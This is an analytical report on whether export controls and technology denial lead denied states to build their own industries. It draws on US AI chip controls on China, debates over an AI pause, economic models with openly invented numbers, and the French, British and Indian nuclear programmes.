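# Historical evidence on whether technology denial creates independent industries

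## The claim and how to test it

Technology denial is the refusal by one or more states to let another state acquire a technology, its components or the know-how behind it. Since the 1940s governments have refused one another nuclear designs, computers and rocket engines, and since 2022 the United States has refused China the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence. Governments usually deny technology through export controls, which are laws that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or require a licence for it. They do so for different purposes. Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, mentions both permanent denial and short delays meant to bring a country to the bargaining table.

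Critics of technology denial commonly argue that a country refused something it badly wants will learn to make it. If they are right, denial creates capable states, meaning states that can produce and use the technology. Past refusals supply most of the evidence on how reliably this happens and how many years it takes.

The argument is now loudest over AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel and that developers need by the thousand to train large AI models. The US government has widened its export controls on them in stages since October 2022. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, targets the renting of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts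 of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it closes a way round the existing limits on shipping chips.

News coverage includes evidence for both sides of the dispute. Foreign data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The president of the Chinese technology company Tencent told investors that the loss of this supply "sets everyone back in China". Analysts in the same article predict that Chinese firms will now treat home-grown chips as a priority rather than a back-up plan.

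Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for denial in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in early 2025. Amodei argued that very powerful AI will take millions of chips, and that only well-enforced controls can stop China from getting them. If the controls succeed, Amodei expects the US and its allies to be the only ones with such systems, "at least temporarily". Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the policy defeats itself, because cutting Chinese companies off from the best chips only helps Beijing move towards the self-sufficiency it wants.

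Critics of the controls often cite Nvidia's loss of market share in China, but this is a poor measure of how good Chinese chips are, because Washington and Beijing both pushed that share down. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American company, which leads the world market for AI chips, told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants". According to the agency's report, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Beijing was already steering buyers towards domestic chips by the time Washington agreed to let some Nvidia sales resume.

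### The small-club premise

The dispute matters not only to chip exporters but also to some researchers who want an AI pause, an agreed halt or cap on the development of the most advanced AI systems. Most pause proposals depend on the small-club premise, that a pause is workable because only a few states can build frontier AI and they will stay few while it lasts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China. It estimates that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt on everyone else, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years.

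Probably only a few companies can build frontier AI models now. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five in the United States and one in China that could make models at or near the frontier. The cost of entry may also be rising. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, projects that training one frontier model by 2030 will take millions of chips if current trends continue. AI chips also come from few enough factories to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of factories needed for AI chip production at fewer than 20.

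The critics' reply casts doubt on whether the club would stay small. A pause of this kind would itself depend on denial, since Scher and colleagues want export controls on AI chips and chipmaking inputs, aimed mainly at states outside the agreement. If denial leads states to build independent industries, the controls that enforce the pause would also slowly enlarge the club. This would not have to happen reliably, because one determined outsider with its own chip factories might be enough to undermine the pause. Scher and colleagues also expect that the halt may have to last for decades, so a fifteen-year delay, which would be a major success in trade policy, could still be too short.

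Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) challenges the premise on different grounds. It argues that developers short of chips make their algorithms more efficient, so chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Amodei replies that American companies adopt the same efficiency gains and use them to build still better models. His reply holds up better in a race than in a pause, when the leaders stop advancing. In either case, this dispute is about whether a state needs the denied technology at all, and the history of denial cannot settle that question.

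### Levels of capability, and two dates

People who disagree about whether a country "has" a technology often mean different levels of capability. Demonstration is making one working device, repeat production is making many regardless of cost, and competitive scale is making enough of them at a quality and cost near the leaders'.

Chipmaking machines show how far apart the levels can be. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines focus the light through a layer of very pure water, and with repeated exposures they can produce chips down to the generation the industry labels 7 nanometres. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines print finer features, and only the Dutch company ASML has brought them to market. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) relays Reuters reporting on both kinds in China. An EUV prototype completed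 in early 2025 could generate the right light but had not yet produced a working chip, so it fell just short of a demonstration. Domestic immersion DUV machines had reportedly entered mass production by July 2026, which would count as repeat production.

Neither report covers competitive scale in much detail. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, ASML had arguably pre-commercial machines from 2006, and commercial production with them began in 2019. The forecast argues that large-scale commercial manufacturing is the only milestone that matters. That seems right for AI chips, because developers need so many of them. It is wrong for nuclear weapons, because a government may want only a handful, even at ruinous cost. Successful bomb programmes are therefore weaker evidence about chips than they appear to be.

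The year a state reaches a given level of technology matters as much as the level itself. A state's capability date is the year it can first use a technology at that level, however it obtained it. Its independence date is the year it can produce the technology at that level without the denied foreign inputs. A country that imports all its AI chips has reached its capability date but may be decades from independence. Each independence date also needs to specify which inputs it covers. AI Futures Project points out that if China builds its own EUV machines but runs them on Japanese photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on the wafer), it remains exposed to export controls.

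If foreign suppliers sell a technology to a hypothetical country, the country has it in 2020 but, because good imports are available, doesn't make its own until 2045. If they refuse, it starts developing its own immediately and succeeds in 2035.

| | Suppliers sell | Suppliers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Capability date | 2020 | 2035 |
| Independence date | 2045 | 2035 |

The table supports both a defender of the refusal, who will point to the fifteen years the country went without the technology, and a critic, who will point to the ten years from 2035 to 2045, when suppliers could otherwise still have threatened to cut the country off. A state that can make something unaided can also use it, so the capability date never falls after the independence date, and under a complete denial the two coincide. Such a denial delays capability and hastens independence whenever the state builds the technology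 later than it would have bought it but sooner than it would otherwise have built it.

Much of the published argument comes from people looking at different rows. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* says that "Delays are not the same as strategic success". Whether that is true depends on what happens during the delay. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* makes timing the core of the debate. It says that if transformative AI arrives within two or three years, the controls could hold China back when it matters, but if it takes a decade or more, China will probably have its own chip industry by then. For a long pause, the independence date is probably the most important one, because after it the members have no supply left to withhold.

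However, the invented numbers rest on a heavily disputed assumption, that denial brings independence forward at all. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says it "clearly" has in China's case. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues the opposite: Chinese firms with free access would take American parts apart, extract know-how through joint ventures and reach self-reliance sooner. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, also doubts the "reassuring story" that a well-supplied China will stay dependent on American technology. If these sceptics are right, the last cell of the table should read 2050 or later, and denial delays both dates.

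### Four obstacles to an answer

The most basic difficulty is that we cannot observe what would have happened to the same state had others not denied it the technology. Gregory Allen, a CSIS adviser, told a US Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that Chinese firms rose just as fast in solar cells and electric cars, where the US applied no export controls and sometimes helped (Allen 2025, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). So growth that follows a denial was not necessarily caused by it. Allen did not claim that controls would have stopped the solar industry, and he warned against "cursory anecdotal evidence" in either direction.

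His side of the argument has the same gap. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says it is "entirely possible" that China would already lead in AI without the controls, but nobody can check that. Comparing branches of one industry helps a little. Allen interprets a Bernstein Research review of China's chip sector as showing that market conditions and technical complexity predict progress better than the severity of controls does. But Washington aims its controls at the most complex products, so the effects of complexity and controls are hard to separate.

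Many programmes are also older than the denial that supposedly provoked them. FDD stresses that China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014. Even the Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), which argues that the controls help Beijing by giving it an incentive to build its own industry, traces the first Chinese strategy papers on chip dependence to 2009. Export controls imposed in 2022 cannot have started these efforts, though they may have sped them up.

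It is hard to date the start of a denial, because the fear of one can be enough to make a company start replacing foreign technology. Allen reports that the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC began replacing its American equipment in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it, with more than 800 people working on this full-time across the company and its suppliers. YMTC had seen Washington act against the telecoms company ZTE the year before. Allen takes this as strong evidence that controls raised the desire for home-made equipment, but adds that desire alone does not produce the equipment. Part of a denial can also come after the achievement it is meant to prevent. Goswami recounts that the main nuclear exporters formed their suppliers' group in response to India's 1974 test.

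Leakage is another problem, since few denied states go entirely without the technology. They smuggle it, stockpile it before the rules take effect, buy whatever remains legal or hire foreigners who know the work. For a year after the first chip controls, Nvidia could lawfully sell China slightly weaker versions of its best products, and according to the CSIS paper on DeepSeek, there was little reason to smuggle while they were available. Smuggling came later, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The estimate relies partly on trade statistics, in which China records 75 times more server imports by value from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some of that gap has legitimate causes, since China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it was sent,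 and the category includes ordinary servers. The high unit price of servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia is harder to explain in these ways.

Leakage makes the test harder to interpret in two ways. First, a state that advances on smuggled goods gains a capability sooner without becoming any more independent, but observers may credit its home industry. They could easily make this mistake with the Chinese EUV prototype, which, according to AI Futures Project, reportedly contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines and drew on the knowledge of former ASML employees. Second, if a state's industry stays weak, leakage may have left it with too little pressure to build one, in which case we can learn little from its failure about what a tight denial would do.

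The last obstacle is that successes are better remembered than failures. France and India are the usual examples of countries that were refused a technology and built it anyway, and they are well known because their programmes produced bombs and rockets. A government that was refused a reactor and dropped the idea left historians little to write about. Five known successes could be five out of six attempts or five out of fifty, and these rates would support opposite policies. Suppliers complicate the count further because they have the most reason to refuse the states they think are most likely to succeed, some of which would have succeeded under any policy. Calculating an unbiased success rate requires a list of all the states that wanted the technology, whether or not they succeeded.

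## Economic reasons denial can help or hinder a home industry

When a country loses its foreign supplier, its own firms have more reason to make the product but fewer means to make it. Critics and defenders of denial disagree mainly about which effect is stronger.

### Forces that favour home producers

Induced innovation is the tendency of inventors to look for ways to save or replace whatever has become scarce or expensive. In 1932 the economist John Hicks described how rising wages lead firms to look harder for machines that save labour. Denial can have the same effect. When foreign chips stop arriving, the remaining ones cost more, buyers accept inferior substitutes, and developing substitutes becomes more profitable. However, the theory explains the direction of research better than its success. A firm that is short of chips may learn to get by with fewer, which does not help the country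 make them, and the engineers who work on substitutes have to leave other projects.

Denial also gives home producers a protected market. Normally a newcomer has to compete with leaders whose products are better and cheaper, so it sells little and is slow to gain the production experience that lowers costs, an effect called learning by doing. Suppose unit costs fall by a fifth with every doubling of total output. A newcomer that starts at twice the leader's cost must then expand its total output almost ninefold to reach the leader's present cost, and by then the leader's cost will have fallen further. An embargo removes the leader from the home market and lets the newcomer charge enough to stay in business while its costs fall. Governments have long used tariffs for this purpose, which economists call infant-industry protection, but under denial a foreign government provides the protection.

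The country denying the technology can also remove this protection by lifting its restrictions, perhaps just as the home product is ready. Goswami claims that a country that develops its own substitutes reduces its dependence irreversibly. This is true only if the new firms' costs have fallen enough for them to survive the return of imports, or if their government then keeps imports out, as Beijing has partly done by steering buyers away from Nvidia.

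Finally, denial makes subsidies easier to justify. *Power and Resilience* (Kooi, 2024) gives a formal reason why a government might pay them. In its model, two countries bargain under the threat of a conflict, and the one that would lose less from a conflict can resist more of the other's demands. A chip factory can reduce a country's loss, but its owner earns nothing from the better terms the government obtains, so private firms build too few factories. Kooi concludes that the government should subsidise the investment directly rather than restrict imports. If so, a government that wants a chip industry could pay for one while still buying chips abroad, and denial may matter mainly because it leads the government to believe it needs one.

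### Forces against them

Denial most obviously hurts a home industry by cutting off inputs and tools, and the harm depends on what foreign states withhold. If they withhold only finished chips, a home chipmaker gains customers and can still get the equipment to supply them, but it loses that ability if they withhold lithography machines too. Goswami advises states that deny technology to concentrate on a few critical technologies that are hard to reverse-engineer, because a broad denial gives the target a stronger incentive to develop substitutes. But a broad denial also takes away more of the means of developing them, so a narrower one may not always be better.

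Suppliers of complicated machines also provide knowledge. Their engineers install the equipment, work out why too many chips come out faulty and tell customers what the next generation will require. Much of this knowledge is not in any manual, and buyers of smuggled machines do not get it.

The protected home market is also smaller than the world market. Exporters that relied on the denied input lose sales abroad and then buy less from home suppliers too. Engineers spend years on problems that foreigners have already solved. Goswami accepts that developing the most complex technologies at home can take decades and enormous sums, and that states denied them usually look for other suppliers or indirect ways to buy.

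### Absorptive capacity

Whether denial helps or hinders a home industry depends heavily on the country's absorptive capacity, its ability to understand, copy, spread and improve a technology it has obtained. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who made the term well known in a 1990 paper about firms, argued that this ability depends largely on what a firm already knows. For a country, that means trained engineers, makers of precision parts and companies that have produced the previous generation of the technology. A country that has these may need only a few imported samples to start, but if they are missing, companies in the rest of the economy may learn very little even from a complete imported factory, a problem in Soviet computing.

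Goswami likewise expects countries with strong research, ample money and mature industries to cope best with denial. The timing of a denial therefore matters, because people learn a technology partly by using and repairing it. An early denial can prevent a country from acquiring the skills it would need to replace the imports, while a country denied after decades of open trade may already have them. States that sell freely for a generation and then stop are therefore probably more likely to create a competitor than states that never sold.

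### An invented investment decision

A hypothetical firm is deciding whether to develop a home-made chip. All the numbers here are invented. The firm invests if

chance of success × share of home market won × market value > R&D cost

where market value is the total profit that all sellers will make in the home market over the chip's life. While foreign supply continues, the firm has good tools and good advice, so its chance of success is 0.5 and its R&D costs $1bn, but it can expect to win only 5% of the market. Under denial the chance drops to 0.3 and the cost rises to $3bn, but the share it can win rises to 60%. The table gives the firm's expected gain or loss.

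| Home market | With foreign supply | Under denial |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | −$0.75bn | −$1.2bn |
| $20bn | −$0.5bn | +$0.6bn |
| $50bn | +$0.25bn | +$6bn |

In the $10bn market the firm never invests, and denial makes investing even less worthwhile. In the $20bn market it invests only under denial. The same embargo can therefore create an industry in a large country but only do harm in a small one. With these numbers, denial changes the decision only in markets worth between about $17bn and $40bn.

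If the prize is above $40bn, the firm invests with or without denial, and denial cuts its chance of success from 50% to 30%. This is close to FDD's argument that Chinese firms with free access would reach self-reliance sooner. One reply is that a prize this large attracts rivals. If three firms try under denial, each with an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%, though together they spend $9bn, compared with $1bn for one firm with foreign supply. Their chances are unlikely to be independent, however, if all three lack the same foreign machine.

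Small changes can also reverse the result in the $20bn market. The firm needs at least a 25% chance of success to invest under denial, so a country gets no industry if its weaker absorptive capacity lowers that chance to 20%. The firm also stops investing if it sees more than about an 18% chance that the foreign government will lift the embargo before the chip is ready, which would cut the firm's share back to 5%. So a denial that looks temporary may deprive a country of imports without giving anyone a reason to replace them.

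The government could also subsidize the firm. In the $10bn market, it would take a subsidy of a little over $0.75bn to get the firm to invest with foreign supply, or a little over $1.2bn under denial. The project is also more likely to succeed with foreign supply. If a government would pay in either case, denial only makes the industry more expensive and less certain. The critics' argument is much stronger for governments that would not have paid without denial.

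### What formal models assume about the target

Economists have recently started to model such choices in more detail. As early as 1945, Albert Hirschman examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its economy to gain leverage over its neighbours (IMF 2026). The newer models are also mostly about leverage, and they differ in what the target can do.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, derive a formula for what a country loses when a powerful state cuts it off:

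loss = β × (1 / (σ − 1)) × log(1 / (1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes on the goods it loses, σ measures how easily it can replace them with other goods, and β measures how output responds when the country uses more of every input. Suppose the lost goods make up 5% of spending and β is close to 1. The country then loses about 5% of its consumption if σ is 2, and about 23% if σ is 1.2. If σ is 1 or below, production stops.

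The formula is useful for measuring the immediate damage, but it treats σ as fixed, while critics argue that a denied country will work to make replacement easier. Clayton and colleagues extend the model so that producers choose in advance which inputs to make, and in that version the prospect of a cut-off moves production home. They also say that threatening to withhold ASML's machines from China works only as long as China cannot buy or make close substitutes, and it is unclear how long that will be.

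*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how governments respond to the fear of being cut off. They expect a dominant country to exploit their dependence, so they subsidise home alternatives and restrict foreign ones before it makes any demand. YMTC did something similar when it began replacing American equipment in 2019. In the simplest version of the model, which covers financial services, every country cuts itself off completely and all end up worse off, because each small home system lacks the scale of the shared one. The dominant country can do better by committing in advance to limit its coercion, which persuades others to keep using its system.

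The same paper finds that a country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of an entire input, so controlling 95% of the input gives it much more power than controlling 85%. Under the simple formula, if the target can buy no replacement, its loss from an 85% cut in supply is over a third smaller, on a logarithmic scale, than its loss from a 95% cut. A modest, high-cost home industry can therefore weaken a supplier's leverage considerably, long before the industry reaches competitive scale.

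These results favour the critics, but they depend on a generous assumption. In the simplest version, a country makes its home alternative directly from local resources, with no need to invent it and no risk of failure, and the alternative improves as more domestic firms use it. This may be reasonable for a payment system but is much less so for an EUV machine.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Great Game*, make nearly the opposite assumption. They model the US and China as rivals that sell each other inputs such as chips, use them to make products such as AI, and sell those products to the rest of the world. The unit cost of the final product falls as total output rises:

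unit cost = cost of inputs − ξ × total output

where ξ is the strength of the economies of scale. Denying chips to the rival raises its input costs, and if it then sells less, it also loses some of the benefit of scale. The denying country may press third countries to stop buying the rival's products, which shrinks its market further. The model predicts this kind of containment when the two countries' products are close substitutes, because a strong rival then gives everyone else an alternative supplier. But each country starts with a fixed stock of its own inputs, so the rival cannot respond by building a better chip industry. The model can explain why a government would want to impose export controls, but it cannot test whether they backfire, because it rules out the response that critics predict.

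Two other models suggest that a state should keep selling if it wants leverage later. *Strategic (Dis)Integration* (Becko and O'Connor, 2025) examines how a country should prepare for a conflict in which it may use trade as a weapon. In the model, the country should use peacetime trade to encourage foreigners to make investments that will leave their prices more sensitive to trade once the conflict begins. Applied to the US and China, the model implies that the best American policy promotes both imports and exports. Kooi gives the example of Russia selling Germany cheap gas, so that Germans build factories that lose much of their value when the gas stops.

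In both models, the target's capital adjusts to peacetime trade, so trade can deepen its dependence. If the target also learns from what it buys, the same trade raises its absorptive capacity and may produce a competitor. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese firms did more research after a 2007 US rule. They argue that such models also need to allow for controls that lead the target to innovate and so make it more resilient.

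*Strategic Resilience*, by Becko and O'Connor, focuses on how a small country's government prepares to face a larger trading partner that wants political concessions. When the two countries want nearly the same thing, or very different things, the government uses subsidies only to get better prices in trade. When the gap is moderately small, it subsidises equipment that would be useful if trade stopped. When the gap is moderately large, it adds further subsidies that are economically costly but prevent the coercion. So even a government that plans ahead will not always respond to a greater threat with a bigger push for self-sufficiency.

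Theory therefore cannot settle whether denial helps or hinders a home industry, because the answer depends on the size of the market, the chance of success, how long firms expect the denial to last and what the government would have done anyway. Theory is even less useful for predicting how quickly any effect would appear, because these models divide time into stages such as peace and conflict, and a stage could last two years or thirty. An economist could assign lengths in years to the stages, but would first need to know how quickly denied countries learn to make what they have lost access to. Clayton and colleagues list credible causal evidence on economic threats among the field's main needs.

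## Nuclear programmes in France and India

France and India both built nuclear weapons despite other countries' refusals to help them, and their histories provide dates for the stages that economic models leave undated. Neither case shows the effect of denial alone. When the US Congress ended nuclear cooperation with other countries through the McMahon Act of 1946, France already had an atomic energy commission and several scientists who had worked on the Allied wartime project. India made its first device with plutonium from a Canadian reactor, and foreign suppliers cut India off only afterwards.

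A fission bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is a rare form of uranium that an enrichment plant has to separate from the common form. Plutonium forms in a reactor's uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant then extracts it chemically. France and India both began with plutonium. Their early reactors ran on natural uranium, so neither country needed an enrichment plant first, but such reactors need very pure graphite or heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Suppliers could refuse to provide the uranium, the heavy water, the reactor, the reprocessing plant or the know-how, but they rarely refused all of them at once.

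### What France already had

In 1939 French scientists were among the leaders in nuclear physics. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had shown in Paris that a splitting uranium atom releases further neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible. They acquired the world's stock of heavy water from Norway, and when France fell in June 1940, Halban and Kowarski took 26 cans of it to England. Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys*, a summary of a thesis by Hervé Delime, traces the post-war French programme directly to this group.

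The exiles joined the British atomic project and moved with it to Montreal at the end of 1942. At almost the same time, the United States stopped sharing its results with the British and Canadians. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist in the Montreal group, recalled in a 1986 interview that this made them "very anti-American" (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt, 1986*, 1986).

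The United States restored some cooperation after August 1943, but not on plutonium. Goldschmidt had spent three months of 1942 in Chicago with the team that isolated the first visible quantity of plutonium. In Montreal he led a group that developed its own solvent method for extracting it, and France later used a method derived from that one. The American refusal therefore led to a substitute within a few years, but the group that developed it was led by someone who had recently worked with the American team.

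In July 1944 three of the French scientists broke their promise of secrecy to the British and told General de Gaulle, who was passing through Ottawa, about the coming atomic bomb. His government founded the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA) in October 1945. The McMahon Act was passed the following year, so it cannot have prompted that decision, though the wartime refusals may have contributed. Goldschmidt said the refusals had led him and his colleagues to favour breaking the American monopoly.

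A month after the CEA's founding, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to keep their nuclear knowledge secret and to buy all the uranium they could. In January 1946 the Americans insisted that no Frenchman continue working on the Canadian project, and Goldschmidt had to leave less than three weeks after signing a contract for another year. The McMahon Act then made the secrecy law, but France had little left to lose. Delime argues that the Act left France better placed than Britain because France had never been a formal partner.

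### From the first reactor to the hydrogen bomb

The attempt to corner the raw materials did not stop France. The CEA had uranium that Belgians had lent before the war and that had been hidden in Morocco. Norway agreed to sell the CEA five tons of heavy water. Kowarski used these materials to build France's first reactor, which started in December 1948. By then prospectors had also found uranium in France itself. Goldschmidt said that France could not have had an independent programme without this ore, so the outcome of the denial depended partly on geological luck.

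France also had good civilian reasons to want reactors. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Postwar France* describes a country with too little coal, no oil and frequent power cuts, where a peaceful nuclear energy programme made sense and also offered a route to a bomb.

In 1952 Félix Gaillard, the minister in charge, and Pierre Guillaumat, the CEA's general manager, started a five-year plan to produce about 50 kilograms of plutonium a year. The CEA was already building its plutonium centre at Marcoule, near Avignon, in 1954, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *The CIA Declassified Reports on The French Nuclear Weapons Program (1959)*. Governments in those years often lasted only a few months, but Guillaumat stayed in his post, so the ability to make a bomb advanced faster than any decision to make one.

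In December 1954, Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France called about forty people together to discuss that decision. Goldschmidt, who attended, recalled in another session for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that Mendès France told the meeting France counted for nothing in international relations without the bomb. The bomb would also set France apart from West Germany, which had just renounced atomic weapons as a condition of rearming. Mendès France told his finance minister to find the money for a bomb and a submarine engine. Many generals opposed the plan because they feared losing funds they needed in Algeria.

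Some historians date France's decision to build the bomb to 1954, but it was not yet secure. Guy Mollet, who became prime minister in 1956, at first wanted France to renounce the bomb for the sake of European integration. He changed his mind when he saw that renunciation would endanger the negotiations for a common market. That autumn the United States and the Soviet Union forced France and Britain to abandon their attack on Egypt during the Suez crisis, and Goldschmidt recalled that Mollet was "fanatically in favor" of the bomb from then on. Cohen's *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt* also describes France as undecided about military uses in September 1956, weeks before the attack. In early 1958 Gaillard, by then prime minister, scheduled the first test for early 1960. De Gaulle returned to power a few months later and only had to approve the plan. France exploded its first bomb in the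 Sahara on 13 February 1960.

France's test came fourteen years after the McMahon Act, but France was not trying to build a bomb for much of that time. The test came eight years after the plutonium plan, a little over five years after the Mendès France meeting and just over three years after Suez. The time since the plutonium plan is probably the fairest measure of how long the work took, because the bomb required the plutonium.

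The denial had also loosened by then. President Eisenhower offered other countries reactor technology for peaceful purposes in 1953, and at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists from both sides of the Cold War published most of what they knew, except about enrichment and bomb design. France published its plutonium extraction method there, and the Americans and British then published theirs. But Canada still would sell uranium to France only for peaceful uses, while it sold uranium to the United States and Britain without that condition.

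In this report's terms, the 1960 explosion was a demonstration. De Gaulle's government moved to repeat production in 1961, when it began a programme of weapons for aircraft, missiles and submarines. France tested a hydrogen bomb, which can be about a thousand times more powerful than an atomic bomb, in 1968, eight years after its first explosion. The same step took Britain five years and China three. Goldschmidt attributed China's speed to Soviet help, because a Soviet fusion scientist had told him that the Chinese got all their know-how from Russia. His evidence is second-hand, but the order of the three countries is what one would expect if help with weapon design saves time.

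French work on submarine reactors was a more direct test of the effects of refusal. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower offered interested NATO allies the technology of the American nuclear submarine. Britain got it easily. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American naval reactor programme, persuaded a congressional committee to deny it to France, arguing that the secrets would leak to Moscow. Congress did let France buy enriched uranium to fuel a submarine reactor of its own design, and French engineers had one working on land by 1964. Goldschmidt called the refusal "a blessing in disguise", because it led France to learn about the pressurised-water reactors that were generating most of its electricity by 1986. He probably gave it too much credit, since French industry built those power stations under licence from the American company Westinghouse. The refusal was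 also narrow, because the United States withheld the reactor design but supplied the enriched uranium, which was the hardest input to obtain.

### Britain under the same law

Britain is the natural comparison with France because the McMahon Act cut off both countries. The Act hurt Britain more, since Roosevelt had promised it full cooperation after the war. Britain still tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, six years after the Act and more than seven years before France.

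The Act applied to both countries, so it cannot explain that gap. According to Goldschmidt, the gap arose because about twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed and built their bombs, while the French exiles had worked on reactors and chemistry. Britain also belonged to the group that was buying up the world's uranium, and its government decided to build a bomb in 1947, at least seven years before France did. A country's experience and politics apparently mattered more than the refusal.

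After 1958 the comparison between Britain and France favours the critics of denial. The United States resumed weapons cooperation with Britain, licensed its submarine reactor to the British and later sold them Polaris missiles. By 1986, according to Goldschmidt, Britain depended on the Americans for the highly enriched uranium and tritium in its weapons, while France made its own. Britain had reached its independence date in 1952 but partly gave up that independence when a better supplier became available.

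But France may have stayed independent by choice. Goldschmidt, asked whether more American and British help in the late 1950s would have changed de Gaulle's mind, said that de Gaulle would never have accepted help that limited his freedom to use the bomb. In 1963 de Gaulle turned down President Kennedy's suggestion of assistance for the same reason. If Goldschmidt was right, the United States could not have made France dependent by offering help.

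### Secret American help

Washington later helped France in secret. In WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais dates the change to 1970, when President Nixon concluded that the United States could not stop the French programme and might as well benefit from it. In *Memorandum from Henry A. Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971), Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommended limited assistance with ballistic missiles and with advanced computers, which Washington had earlier refused to sell. He also discussed help with nuclear safety. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* includes a presidential order to go ahead with limited missile assistance on an interim basis.

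Help with the warheads themselves was legally harder. American officials used what they called negative guidance, which History News Network compares to twenty questions. French scientists could learn from American responses whether they were on the right track without receiving a design. By late 1973 the two sides had agreed to use this method for the trigger of a French warhead, according to a memorandum in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. *Memorandum from John B. Walsh to the Secretary of Defense* (1974) lists the missile and safety assistance provided by December 1973 and suggests ways to expand it.

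Tertrais writes that the United States is not known to have supplied a warhead design or anything else that France could not have developed alone. The historian William Burr, who published many of the documents, told Energy Daily that it was unclear how much France had gained, because the French records remained classified. American help came too late to affect the 1960 or 1968 test, but it makes France's later missiles and their more advanced warheads weaker evidence of what a country denied technology can do alone.

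### How much of the French programme denial explains

Goldschmidt himself makes the strongest case that denial was a cause. He said that the secrecy and the uranium monopoly "obliged France" and other countries to develop their programmes independently. France might otherwise have become a junior partner, as Britain did after 1958, with fewer facilities of its own. The refusals also affected what France built. France failed to persuade its European partners to share an enrichment plant that would have freed them all from American supply, so it built one alone.

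However, the people who decided to build the bomb gave other reasons. Mendès France talked about influence and Germany. Mollet changed his position first because of the European negotiations and then because of the humiliation of Suez, where an ally withheld political support rather than technology. Goldschmidt named both security and prestige as motives and declined to say which mattered more. Joliot-Curie's team had also been working towards a reactor before anyone denied France technology.

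Denial probably explains why France built its bomb alone and took longer to do so, but not why France wanted one. The United States could perhaps have prevented an independent French programme by offering a generous partnership in the late 1940s. By the time de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, probably no offer would have worked.

### India's first device

India received much of the help that France had lacked. France signed an agreement with India in 1951 and trained many of its scientists, Britain trained others, and an American company built India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur. The most important help for the bomb was CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (1996), a campaign group, puts its cost at about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million as foreign aid. The United States supplied the heavy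 water, and the reactor started up in July 1960.

India promised that the reactor and its products would serve "peaceful purposes only", as Abraham and Ramana recount, and the American heavy water came with a similar condition. Canada did not demand international safeguards, or inspections to check for diversion of nuclear material, because no such system existed when it made the deal. India built its own reprocessing plant by the mid-1960s. According to a third session of Goldschmidt's interview with the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, the Indians learned reprocessing chemistry mainly from the British and a little from the French. The French method had also been public since the Geneva conference.

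India kept the military option open from early on. Homi Bhabha, who led its atomic programme until his death in 1966, told Goldschmidt he had once asked Prime Minister Nehru whether India should publicly renounce the bomb. Nehru asked whether Bhabha could make one. When Bhabha said it would probably take ten years, Nehru told him to come back when he was ready. By the early 1960s Bhabha wanted India to show the world that it could make a bomb.

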